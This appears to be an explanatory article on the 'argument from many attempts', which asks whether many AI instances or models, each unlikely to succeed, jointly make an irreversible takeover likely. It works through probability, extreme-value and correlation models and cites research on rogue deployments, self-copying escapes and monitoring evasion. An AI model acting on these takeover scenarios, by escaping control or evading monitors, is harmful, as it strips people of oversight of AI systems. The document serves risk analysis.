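# Best-of-many attempts: whether the luckiest or most capable AI decides catastrophic risk

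## The argument from many attempts, and the terms it uses

Much of the debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence concerns whether an AI system could irreversibly take power from people. People usually ask how likely a single system is to succeed. The argument from many attempts starts from the fact that developers run a great many copies of a popular system at once, and that several developers sell competing systems. If each copy has a slight chance of succeeding at a takeover, the chance that at least one succeeds can be far larger than the chance for any particular copy.

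Suppose a thousand attempts each have one chance in a thousand of success. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the outcome of another, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. (The chance that all of them fail is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%.) A success isn't certain even though the average number of successes is exactly one, because some batches of a thousand produce two or three and others produce none. Still, 63% is more than 600 times the chance of success for any single attempt.

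That jump depends on the attempts being independent. If all thousand depended on the same fact, such as whether a widely used piece of security software has a certain flaw, they would succeed or fail together, and the chance of a takeover would stay at one in a thousand. So most of the disagreement is about whether attempts by real AI systems would be close to independent.

### Models, instances and attempts

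A *model* is one trained set of weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the system responds to input. A released version of Claude or GPT is a model. An *instance* is one running copy of a model, with its own prompt, tools and history. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, said that every copy of Claude loads the same model file and runs the same software, and that the file never changes after launch (quoted in Willison, 2024). Two instances can still behave differently because they receive different prompts and because their word choice is usually partly random.

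An *attempt* is one try at a task by one instance, from start to success or failure. The *per-attempt chance*, *p*, is the probability that an attempt succeeds. It depends on the circumstances as well as the model. The same model is more likely to succeed with internet access and administrator passwords than in a locked-down test environment, so using a single *p* for a thousand attempts is nearly always a simplification.

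A *decisive act* is one that, if it succeeded even once, would give an AI power that people could not take back. Stealing from a bank would not normally count, and neither would an AI copying itself to an outside server, so long as people could still regain control afterwards. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the related term "decisive strategic advantage", which means roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AI tries. An AI with that advantage would win if it tried, whereas the argument from many attempts is about AIs that would probably lose. Showing that a typical instance would fail is not enough to show that the population is safe, because if a thousand instances each had a one-in-a-thousand chance and all of them tried, a takeover could be more likely than not, even though none of them had a decisive strategic advantage.

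### Two meanings of "many"

"Many AIs" can mean many copies of one model or many different models. The arithmetic looks similar, and people switch between the two meanings without noticing, but an attempt succeeds for a different reason in each case.

Copies of one model all have the same ability, so if one succeeds where the others fail, it was lucky. It may have made a good random choice early in a plan, come across an unpatched server, or acted when a supervisor happened to be away. Different models differ in ability, and among them the danger comes mainly from an *outlier model*, one much more capable than the other models of its time. It might succeed at something the others have no chance of doing.

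Suppose one population consists of a thousand copies of one model, each with a *p* of one in a thousand, and another consists of 999 models with no chance and one outlier with a *p* of 63%. If every AI makes one attempt, the two populations are about equally likely to produce a takeover, and the typical AI in both looks harmless. But if someone could rerun the events, the lucky copy would fail 999 times in 1,000, while the outlier would succeed again 63% of the time. Test results from one copy apply to all thousand, but measuring so small a chance would take thousands of trials. In the mixed population, a handful of trials would reveal the danger if the tester picked the outlier.

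In practice the two overlap, since a developer with an outlier model would presumably run it in many copies.

Some takeover scenarios involve many AIs but fall outside this argument, because the outcome depends on the combined effect of all the AIs' actions rather than on the single best attempt. Carlsmith distinguishes between cases where one AI could take over alone, cases where a set of AIs could do so by coordinating, and cases where AIs seek power at around the same time without coordinating. In an example of the last kind, one AI escapes from a laboratory and copies itself across server farms in one country, and some time later another AI does the same in a second country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough and people fail to contain it, they end up disempowered.

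### The five premises

The argument needs five things to be true.

1. *There are many attempts.* Figures on how widely people use AI bear on this, together with records of how often instances misbehave.
2. *Each attempt has a non-zero chance.* The evidence comes from tests of what models can do and from exercises in which people try to defeat the safeguards around them.
3. *One success is enough.* Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence consists of analysis, war games and comparisons with how people have recovered from smaller losses of control.
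4. *The attempts are at least partly independent.* Researchers can study this by running one model repeatedly on the same task, and by checking whether different models make the same errors.
5. *Failures do not stop later attempts.* Incident reports bear on this, because they show how quickly people notice a failed attempt and what they change afterwards.

The argument requires that *p* not be tiny compared with one divided by the number of attempts, which is a much stronger claim than that *p* is non-zero. If *p* is merely non-zero, the total chance can still be very small. For example, a thousand attempts with a one-in-a-billion chance each give a total of about one in a million.

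Whether a single AI could have a *p* of that size depends on what kind of task a takeover is. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI-risk researcher Katja Grace (2022) gives two examples that suggest different answers. If several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty nine and nobody can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten outdoes all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human. The Manhattan Project, by contrast, took a hundred thousand people several years, and adding John von Neumann, one of the most gifted scientists of the century, did not reduce it to an afternoon's work. If a takeover resembles the mathematics problem, the main concern is the best single attempt. If it resembles the Manhattan Project, an AI acting alone has practically no chance, and a thousand AIs each acting alone have hardly more. Grace leans towards the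 Manhattan Project comparison for AIs only somewhat more capable than people.

A decisive act is by definition one that needs to succeed only once, so the substantive claim is that such an act exists and that one instance could carry it out. The AI researcher David Krueger, in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, describes an exercise in Washington in which the players faced an AI that had conspicuously gone rogue. They shut the AI down internationally, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end the players largely agreed that it would probably find a way to outmanoeuvre everyone. The players were informed, but they were judging a fictional case, so their view is weak evidence about what would happen. The exercise does illustrate why the answer might depend on the opposition, because the players had also switched off every AI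 that could have competed with the rogue one. Krueger finds the outcome less clear if other capable AIs are still running.

The uniformity of copies casts more doubt on independence than on any other premise. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, warns that Claude's errors can be "duplicated across conversations". A blind spot that would ruin one attempt can be duplicated in the same way. The phrase "one chance in a thousand" is also ambiguous. It may mean that about one attempt in a thousand would succeed, or it may express a forecaster's doubt about whether the model is capable of the act at all. If it expresses only that doubt, a thousand attempts are no more likely to produce a success than one, because the model either can do it or cannot.

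Carlsmith points out that people can catch AIs attempting a takeover and learn from it, so long as the attempt was not fatal. People may have fully recovered from one escape before they face another six months later, but this is much less likely if the second comes only a few days later. A failed attempt could also encourage more attempts, for instance if it causes disorder that other AIs can exploit, or if its discovery makes the position of other misaligned AIs worse the longer they wait. The simple calculation does not account for the possibility that a failure might reduce or increase the number of later attempts.

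### Trying and succeeding

People in this debate often conflate whether an instance tries with whether its attempt works. Here, an instance "tries" if it takes steps directed at the decisive act, regardless of what is or isn't going on inside the model. The per-attempt chance is the chance that an attempt works, given that the instance tries.

Suppose that a million instances are running and one in a thousand of them makes an attempt. With a *p* of one in a thousand, the chance that at least one of those thousand attempts succeeds is again about 63%, even though an instance picked at random had only one chance in a million of both trying and succeeding. Halving either the share of instances that try or *p* would lower the 63% to about 39%, but the methods for doing so are largely different. Training a model to have better motives reduces the number of attempts, while better computer security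 reduces the chance that an attempt works.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used a similar division when it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were running internally in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether attempts could succeed, given the safeguards). Means and opportunity both concern whether an attempt would succeed. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but that they lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. A small rogue deployment is some way short of a decisive act, although METR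 expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The distinction also helps in interpreting low misbehaviour rates. Krueger complains that many people treat it as good news if AIs misbehave only about 1% of the time. If the misbehaviour were an attempt at a decisive act, 1% of a million instances would be ten thousand attempts. Whether that is frightening depends on *p*, which a misbehaviour rate does not measure.

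An instance's chance of trying is connected to its chance of succeeding, however. An instance that correctly estimated its odds at one in a thousand might decline the gamble. Most of the imagined attempts would then never take place, and the few that did would have better prospects than average. Grace goes further and doubts that many goals would make a takeover worth pursuing, given how difficult it is and how much it requires. But an instance could attempt a takeover without calculating carefully. Krueger expects that some instance will go rogue because its user told it to, because it misread a command, or because it suddenly "snaps". *AI might surprise itself by going rogue* adds that a tendency to grab power might stay latent until the right opportunity appears, and that a shared event, such as a piece of news, could bring it out in most copies at once. Their attempts might still succeed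 or fail independently, but people would have had no time to learn from the early failures.

### Who uses this reasoning, and who doubts it

Krueger uses the argument openly and regards it as "basically guaranteed" that someone's instance of a superintelligent AI will go rogue unless people change course or something else kills them first. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio applies the one-success premise to people, arguing that if the recipe for a rogue AI became generally accessible, one or a few genocidal humans would be enough. Anthropic reasons similarly about misuse when it asks Claude to imagine a thousand users sending the same message, and to consider declining some tasks even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Grace objects that the usual case for AI catastrophe would apply equally to corporations, which pursue goals, seek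 power and exist in great numbers, but which people do not generally regard as a threat to human existence. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay against predictions of AI doom, expects specialisation to matter among leading AI systems as it does among adults, which would make it hard for one system to outdo all the others. Carlsmith thinks people can plausibly prevent any single AI from ever being able to take over alone, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to it, but is less hopeful about sets of AIs that coordinate. Experts also disagree about the wider question of losing control of AI. According to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*, an account of that year's International AI Safety Report, some call it implausible and others think it likely enough to take seriously.

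## Probability theory for independent attempts

The calculation behind the 63% figure works for any per-attempt chance *p* and any number *n* of independent attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds in every other case:

Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Adding the chances of success gives the average number of successes. Twenty independent attempts at 10% each produce two successes on average, but the chance of at least one success is 88%.

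When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is very close to e^(−*np*), where e is about 2.718. With 1/*p* attempts the exponent is −1, so the chance that they all fail is 1/e, or 37%, and the chance of at least one success is 63%. This holds whether *p* is one in a thousand or one in a billion. By the same approximation, about 0.7/*p* attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and 3/*p* attempts give a 95% chance.

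| Per-attempt chance | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | practically 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Nearly the same figures recur along the diagonals because, when *p* is small, the risk depends almost entirely on the product *np*. While *np* is well below one, making ten times as many attempts means nearly ten times the risk. Once *np* is well above one, further attempts add little to the risk, and modest precautions do little to reduce it. If *np* is 10, halving the number of attempts lowers the chance of at least one success only from 99.995% to 99.3%.

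AI researchers use the same formula to study *coverage*, or pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) applies it to each task separately and averages the results. The paper assumes independent attempts and a perfect *checker*, a test that reliably tells a successful attempt from a failed one. The average rises much more slowly than the formula would suggest for any single task, because the model solves the easy tasks in the first few attempts and the hard ones remain. In Levi's fit to results on mathematics and coding problems, the unsolved share eventually shrinks roughly as *k*<sup>−0.35</sup>. At that rate, halving it takes about seven times as many attempts.

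### When the systems differ

If the systems have different chances of success, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that all of them fail is still the product of their individual chances of failing. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose 999 systems each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, one outlier has a 5% chance, and every system makes one attempt. There is a 99.0% chance that all 999 fail and a 95% chance that the outlier fails. Multiplying these gives a 94.1% chance that every system fails, so the chance of at least one success is about 5.9%. The outlier accounts for about 5 percentage points of that, and the other 999 together account for just under one. Shutting down half of the ordinary systems would lower the total to about 5.5%, while shutting down the outlier would lower it to 1.0%.

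The average chance across all thousand systems is 6 in 100,000. A thousand identical systems with that chance would have a total chance of 5.8%, almost the same as the actual total, so anyone who knew the average could ignore the differences between systems. But the average is hard to find. Someone who tested 100 of the systems, chosen at random, would miss the outlier nine times out of ten and would then put the total at about 1%, however carefully they tested those 100.

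The outlier matters even more if it can try repeatedly. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, it has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts, whereas the ordinary systems would need about 69,000 attempts between them to reach roughly even odds.

### How good the best of many is likely to be

That example assumes an outlier. To see how far ahead the best of *n* systems would usually be, suppose that each system's ability is an independent random draw from the same distribution. The best system falls below some level *x* only if all of them do, so if each does with probability F(*x*), the best does with probability F(*x*)ⁿ. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables* (Majumdar, Pal and Schehr, 2019) starts from this exact result. If an act needs an ability above *x*, a given system has enough with probability 1 − F(*x*), and at least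 one of the *n* systems does with probability 1 − F(*x*)ⁿ, which is the at-least-one formula in another form.

The most familiar distribution is the normal distribution, or bell curve. About two-thirds of draws from it fall within one standard deviation of the mean. No exact formula exists for the average of the highest draw, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it. The best of 10 draws averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 averages 2.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) provides an approximation for up to 100 million draws. It gives an average of 3.2 standard deviations above the mean for the best of a thousand draws and 4.9 for the best of a million.

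These figures apply to any normal distribution after rescaling. If systems average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the best of a thousand would typically score about 82 and the best of a million about 99. Returns diminish quickly, since the extra 999,000 systems raise the top score only about as much as the first ten did. The expected maximum of *n* draws cannot be more than √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the mean. This limit also holds for correlated draws, and *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random networks, notes that for large *n* independent draws give the highest expected maximum.

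When ability is normally distributed, the best system in a large population is also likely to be only slightly better than the second best. With ten draws, the second best averages 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, about half a standard deviation behind the best. With a million draws, the gap shrinks to about 0.2 standard deviations. It would therefore be surprising for one system to be thousands of times more likely to succeed than any other, unless small differences in ability produced very large differences in *p* on that task.

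Other distributions have much longer tails. If an outcome is the product of many independent factors, its logarithm is roughly normal, which makes the outcome roughly lognormal. The physicist William Shockley used this idea in 1957 to explain why a few scientists in a laboratory publish many times more papers than their colleagues. A scientist who is somewhat better than average at each of several stages of research ends up far ahead because the advantages multiply. A power-law distribution has an even longer tail. Doubling a value divides the chance of exceeding it by the same number, however large the value is.

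| Number of draws | Normal: standard deviations above the mean | Lognormal: multiple of the median | Power law: multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 12 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 26 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 130 | 940 |

The lognormal column assumes that the logarithm of a draw has a standard deviation of 1. The power-law column assumes an exponent of 3, so a draw is a quarter as likely to exceed a value twice as large. Both columns show a typical value (the geometric mean) for the best draw. In both, the ratio of the best draw to the median draw grows with the number of draws, and the power-law value overtakes the lognormal value between 100 and 1,000 draws. According to *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the largest of *n* draws from a power law with exponent α grows as *n* to the power 1/(α − 1). With an exponent of 3, a hundred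 times as many draws make the best one about ten times larger.

For this power law, the best draw is typically about 1.6 times the second best, whatever the number of draws. For the lognormal, that ratio falls from about 1.7 with ten draws to about 1.2 with a million.

A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has no finite mean. Any sample still has an average, but that average is a poor predictor of the next sample's, because one enormous value could dwarf all the others. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* lists the intensities of wars and solar flares as examples. If the resources or output of AI systems followed such a law, the average over the systems already tested would be a poor guide to the next hundred.

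### The three families of extremes

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. Its central theorem is that if the distribution of the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the sample size *n* grows, that shape must belong to one of three families. The tail of the original distribution determines which one.

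- *Fréchet*: The original distribution has a power-law tail. The maximum then has a power-law tail too, so it can vary enormously from one sample to another.
- *Gumbel*: The tail has no upper limit but falls faster than any power law, as with the normal and lognormal distributions.
- *Weibull*: The values have a ceiling, such as 100% on a test, and their frequency falls towards it as a power of the remaining distance. As *n* grows, the maximum crowds up against the ceiling. (If the frequency falls away faster than that near the ceiling, the Gumbel family applies instead.)

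Ability and the per-attempt chance can belong to different families. Capability may have no obvious ceiling, but *p* can't exceed 1, so doubling the capability of a system that is already nearly certain to succeed barely raises *p*.

Which family applies depends only on the tail of the distribution, so two populations could be indistinguishable in 99% of their members and still produce very different extremes. The forum post *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the mean. A bell curve that describes most people well therefore underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. The largest of a thousand draws from a normal distribution averages 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, which is already outside the range where the curve fits height.

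The limiting families are also less useful for small populations. Majumdar and colleagues describe convergence to them as "extremely slow", which makes them hard to see even in simulations. For the few dozen models that might compete at any one time, it is better to pick a plausible distribution and calculate F(*x*)ⁿ directly, although the result will still depend on the tail of the chosen distribution.

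### Tasks with many steps

Many acts require a series of things to go right. An AI might have to obtain a password, copy itself to another machine, avoid a monitoring system and so on. Suppose that an act has 20 steps, that each succeeds with the same probability *s* regardless of how the others went, and that any failure ends the attempt. Then *p* is *s* multiplied by itself 20 times, or *s*²⁰:

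- If *s* is 0.7, *p* is 0.08%.
- If *s* is 0.9, *p* is 12%.
- If *s* is 0.99, *p* is 82%.

A hundred attempts at the 0.7 level have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one success, which is less than the 12% chance of a single attempt at the 0.9 level. It would take about 160 attempts at 0.7 to match one at 0.9, and about 2,100 to match one at 0.99.

A gain in skill has this effect because it applies at every step. Multiplying *s* by some factor multiplies *p* by that factor to the 20th power, so raising *s* by 26%, from 0.7 to about 0.88, makes *p* a hundred times larger. With 100 steps, a 5% increase would be enough. With one step, *p* rises only in proportion to *s*, and extra attempts are a much better substitute for skill.

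*Who Should We Fear More* reaches a similar conclusion about biological attacks. In its model, the power of possible attackers follows a power law, so weak attackers far outnumber strong ones. An attacker's chance of success at each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve. If an attack happened, a strong attacker would still probably be responsible. As the number of steps falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source.

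The best system doesn't always account for most of the risk, though. Suppose ability is normally distributed, the average system has a per-step success rate of 0.7, and each additional standard deviation of ability cuts the per-step failure rate by a third. If a hundred such systems each make one attempt at the 20-step act, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, compared with 7.7% if all of them were average. The best of the hundred would typically have a *p* of around 10%, more than a hundred times that of the average system. But about two-thirds of the expected successes come from systems between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations above average, which are weaker than the best but more numerous, so shutting down only the top system would leave most of the risk in place.

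Retrying individual steps also improves the odds far more than retrying the whole act. Two tries at each step raise the step's success rate from 0.7 to 0.91 and *p* from 0.08% to 15%. Two tries at the whole act raise the overall chance of success only to 0.16%. This assumes that the system notices when a step has failed and that the failure doesn't expose it, which a well-monitored AI could not count on.

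*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a 50% chance of success to the length of task a model can complete. With a constant success rate *s* per step, that length is ln(0.5)/ln(*s*) steps. This is about 69 steps if *s* is 99% and about 690 if it is 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

However, their experiments show that *s* isn't constant. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best one in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the conversation included their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned at length before answering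 did not.

Other evidence on the assumption is mixed. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves on 36 combinations of model and task, and the curve implied by a constant *s* fitted best in 28 of them. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to a critical length and then collapsed. If a decisive act exceeded that length, a hundred more attempts might help very little, while a slightly better model could make it feasible.

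In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results on software and research tasks reasonably well. Ord measured task length by the time a human would need, and on this model doubling the length squares the chance of success. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after an analysis by Gus Hamilton showed failure rates falling over the course of a task. If so, agents do better on very long tasks than the constant rate predicts.

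Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves cannot settle the question. Even if every task had a constant failure rate, the harder tasks would account for most of the early failures, so the pooled failure rate would appear to fall. Zhao also ran four experiments in which two open models were given either a short series of steps or one twice as long. Accuracy on the shared steps was lower in the longer version every time, largely because its prompt contained longer lists. A success rate measured on short tasks may therefore overstate success on the same steps in a long plan.

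### What the theory cannot supply

The formulas show how *p*, the tail and the number of attempts combine, but they don't provide the value of *p*. Direct testing can put only a rough upper limit on it. If 1,000 independent test attempts all fail, *p* could still be as high as 0.3%, since an AI with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would fail all 1,000 about one time in twenty. That AI would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,000 attempts.

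Extrapolating from easier tasks is no more reliable. Ord notes that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but differ by a factor of 20 in the length of task an agent can complete 99% of the time. The gap is even larger for very hard tasks. If a task is 100 times longer than one a model completes half the time, a constant failure rate would make the model's chance of success one half to the hundredth power, which is effectively zero. If the failure rate declined at about the typical pace Ord reports, the chance would be roughly 1 in 60,000. On the other curve, with a steepness that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, it would be about 1 in 100. With a 1 in 60,000 chance per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have about a 2% chance of at least one success. With a 1 in 100 chance, at least one success would be practically certain.

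The shape of the tail is just as hard to measure, because extreme results are rare by definition. *Leaky Pipelines* warns that researchers often propose power laws without carefully comparing them with lognormals, which sometimes fit better. The two can look alike over the observed range but imply very different values for the best of a million attempts. Extreme value theory can extrapolate from the worst results in a small test to a much larger deployment, but only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the range of the test.

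Independence is also an assumption, and METR's data give some reason to doubt it. Zhao cites an analysis of cases in which a model attempted the same task several times. In 83% of them, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected under independence. One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. A model with a 50% success rate at a given length may reliably solve half of those tasks and fail the others however often it tries.

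## Probability theory for correlated attempts

When attempts share weaknesses or targets, the formulas for independent attempts overstate the chance that at least one succeeds, and the error can be slight or enormous. This can happen with different models as well as with copies of the same model, because different models often share training data and software.

The simplest case is a shared blind spot. Suppose that with probability *c* every copy has the same gap in its knowledge, which makes success impossible, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*. Then:

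Chance of at least one success = (1 − *c*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ)

Adding copies moves the second factor towards 1 but doesn't change the first, so the chance can never exceed 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 80% and *q* is 0.5%, a single attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, as in the earlier examples. Ten attempts have a 1.0% chance of at least one success, almost exactly as if they were independent. A thousand attempts have a 20% chance, compared with 63% if they were independent, and a million attempts still have a 20% chance.

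This ceiling holds only if the blind spot makes success impossible. If it left each attempt one chance in 100,000, a thousand attempts would still have only a 21% chance of producing a success, but a million would almost certainly produce one. Anyone relying on the ceiling therefore has to show that no prompt, tool or lucky accident can get an instance past the blind spot, which is much harder than showing that instances usually fail.

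In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) prove a general version for teams of AI agents answering a set of questions. As the team grows, the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly rises toward a ceiling, which is the share on which *p* is above zero. A decisive act is a single task, but a forecaster who is unsure of *p* can treat its possible values like the different questions in the set. The ceiling is then the probability that *p* is above zero.

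### The best of many similar systems

Correlation also limits how far the best system stands out in ability. Suppose that each system's ability follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that any two systems' abilities have correlation rho. The ability of system *i* can then be split into a shared part and an individual part:

Ability of system *i* = √rho × *Y* + √(1 − rho) × *U*ᵢ

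*Y* is the same for every system and might represent how well a whole generation of models turned out. Each *U*ᵢ is an independent draw. Since the shared part moves every system equally, the best system is simply the one with the highest *U*ᵢ. The shared part averages zero, which leaves:

Expected best of *n* = √(1 − rho) × expected best of *n* independent draws

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to obtain such averages from the independent case. *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values* (Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju, 2009) derives them from this split.

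With a correlation of 0.9, the square root of one minus the correlation is 0.32. The best of a thousand systems then averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, compared with 3.2 if the systems were independent. According to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the best of four independent draws would do as well. The best of a million systems with the same correlation averages 1.5, about the same as the best of ten independent ones.

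Correlated ability, unlike the blind spot, puts no ceiling on the best draw. *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work on matching the nodes of two networks, uses the same split to show that for very large *n* the best draw grows roughly as √(2(1 − rho) ln *n*). This is the growth for independent draws multiplied by √(1 − rho).

Correlation also makes the best draw much harder to predict. For a thousand independent systems, its standard deviation is only about 0.35, because individual luck largely evens out. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.95, nearly all of it from the shared part. If an act needs an ability three standard deviations above the mean, one system has a 0.13% chance of being capable enough. The chance that at least one of a thousand systems is capable enough is 74% if they are independent and about 2% if their correlation is 0.9. In most of those 2% of cases, the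 whole generation is unusually capable and the best system is not far ahead of the others.

### A shared but unknown chance of success

Each attempt at a decisive act either succeeds or fails, so its outcome needs a different model. Suppose that all attempts have the same *p*, but nobody knows its value. Given *p*, the attempts are independent. To a forecaster they are still correlated, because a success on one attempt is evidence that *p* is high and that the others will succeed too. The copies don't have to communicate for this to happen. Fortuna and Bertalanič give the correlation between two outcomes as:

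rho = variance of *p* / (mean *p* × (1 − mean *p*))

Separate samples are independent on a question whose *p* is fixed and known, but they are correlated across questions of varying difficulty. The second description applies to a decisive act of unknown difficulty. This distinction helps reconcile two papers by Bertalanič and Fortuna. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the earlier one, states that independently sampled answers have zero correlation "by construction". In the later one, they report high correlations for such answers.

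Suppose *p* has a mean of 1% and rho is 0.1. If one attempt succeeds, the chance that any other attempt succeeds rises from 1% to 10.9%. An outcome correlation of 0.1 is therefore a stronger assumption than it looks, since it requires some chance that *p* is 10.9% or higher. If *p* could never exceed 5%, rho could be at most about 0.04.

The beta distribution is a convenient choice for the unknown *p*. It is a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the correlation between outcomes is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). A mean of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 require *a* = 0.09 and *b* = 8.91. The resulting curve is very lopsided, with a 50% chance that *p* is below about 1 in 31,000 and a one-in-six chance that it is above 1%.

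With a beta distribution, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *j* failures in a row is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *j*), or 0.09/(9 + *j*) here. That is 1% for the first attempt and 0.47% after ten failures. Multiplying the chances of failure gives the chance that all *n* attempts fail:

(1 − 0.09/9) × (1 − 0.09/10) × … × (1 − 0.09/(8 + *n*))

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses a product of this kind to predict whether language models will solve mathematics problems if they keep trying. For a thousand attempts the product is 65%, so the chance of at least one success is about 35%. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be more than 99.99%.

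The last column below shows the *equivalent number of independent attempts*, which is how many independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would give the same chance of at least one success.

| Attempts | Chance if independent | Chance with a shared, unknown *p* | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 7 |
| 100 | 63% | 21% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 35% | 43 |
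| 10,000 | practically 100% | 47% | 63 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 65% | 105 |

If attempts are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance of no success falls exponentially, halving with every 69 further attempts. With the shared *p*, it falls roughly as *n*<sup>−0.09</sup>, so making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by 0.81, and halving it takes about 2,200 times as many.

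This happens because *p* can be very small. A thousand attempts will almost certainly produce a success if *p* is well above one in a thousand, and almost certainly won't if *p* is well below it. So the chance of no success is close to the probability that *p* is below 1/*n*. In the example, that probability is 68%, and the exact chance of no success is 65%. As *n* grows, 1/*n* moves towards zero, but much of the beta distribution's probability is still near zero.

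The chance of no success also falls as a power of *n* for any other distribution of *p* whose weight near zero follows a power law, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows with a change of variable. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) prove the converse under mild conditions in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*: if the chance of no success falls as a power of *n*, the distribution of *p* must follow a power law near zero. Levi had already used a beta distribution of difficulty to explain power laws in coverage curves. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, derives a roughly similar decline for loans whose risks depend on a hidden normal variable, so the slow fall isn't specific to the beta distribution.

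The exact figures, however, depend on the choice of distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of their measured success rates stopped at a maximum such as 0.01 or 0.1, whereas a standard beta curve runs all the way to 1. They had to rescale their curves to get a good fit, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a rescaled distribution. The 35% therefore illustrates how much correlation can matter and is not an estimate for any real act.

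Even a small correlation can matter if success is rare. The next table keeps the beta distribution and the thousand attempts but varies rho and the mean *p*.

| Correlation (rho) | Chance of at least one success, mean *p* of 1% | Chance of at least one success, mean *p* of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 35% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 0.7% |
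| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |

A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from zero in most tests, yet at a mean *p* of 0.1% it cuts the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts from 63% to 21%. In the blind-spot example, rho was only 0.004. As a rough guide, correlation starts to matter once the number of attempts approaches 1/rho, which is about ten attempts for a rho of 0.1 and about a thousand for a rho of 0.001.

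### The Kish effective number

Researchers often summarise correlation with the *Kish effective number*, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It measures how much information a sample gives about an average. If people in the same household tend to give similar answers, a thousand interviews within a few households reveal less about public opinion than a thousand interviews with unrelated people.

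The derivation is short. Suppose that each of *n* outcomes has variance σ² and each pair has correlation rho. The variance of their sum consists of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of rho × σ² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (*n* − 1) rho)/*n*

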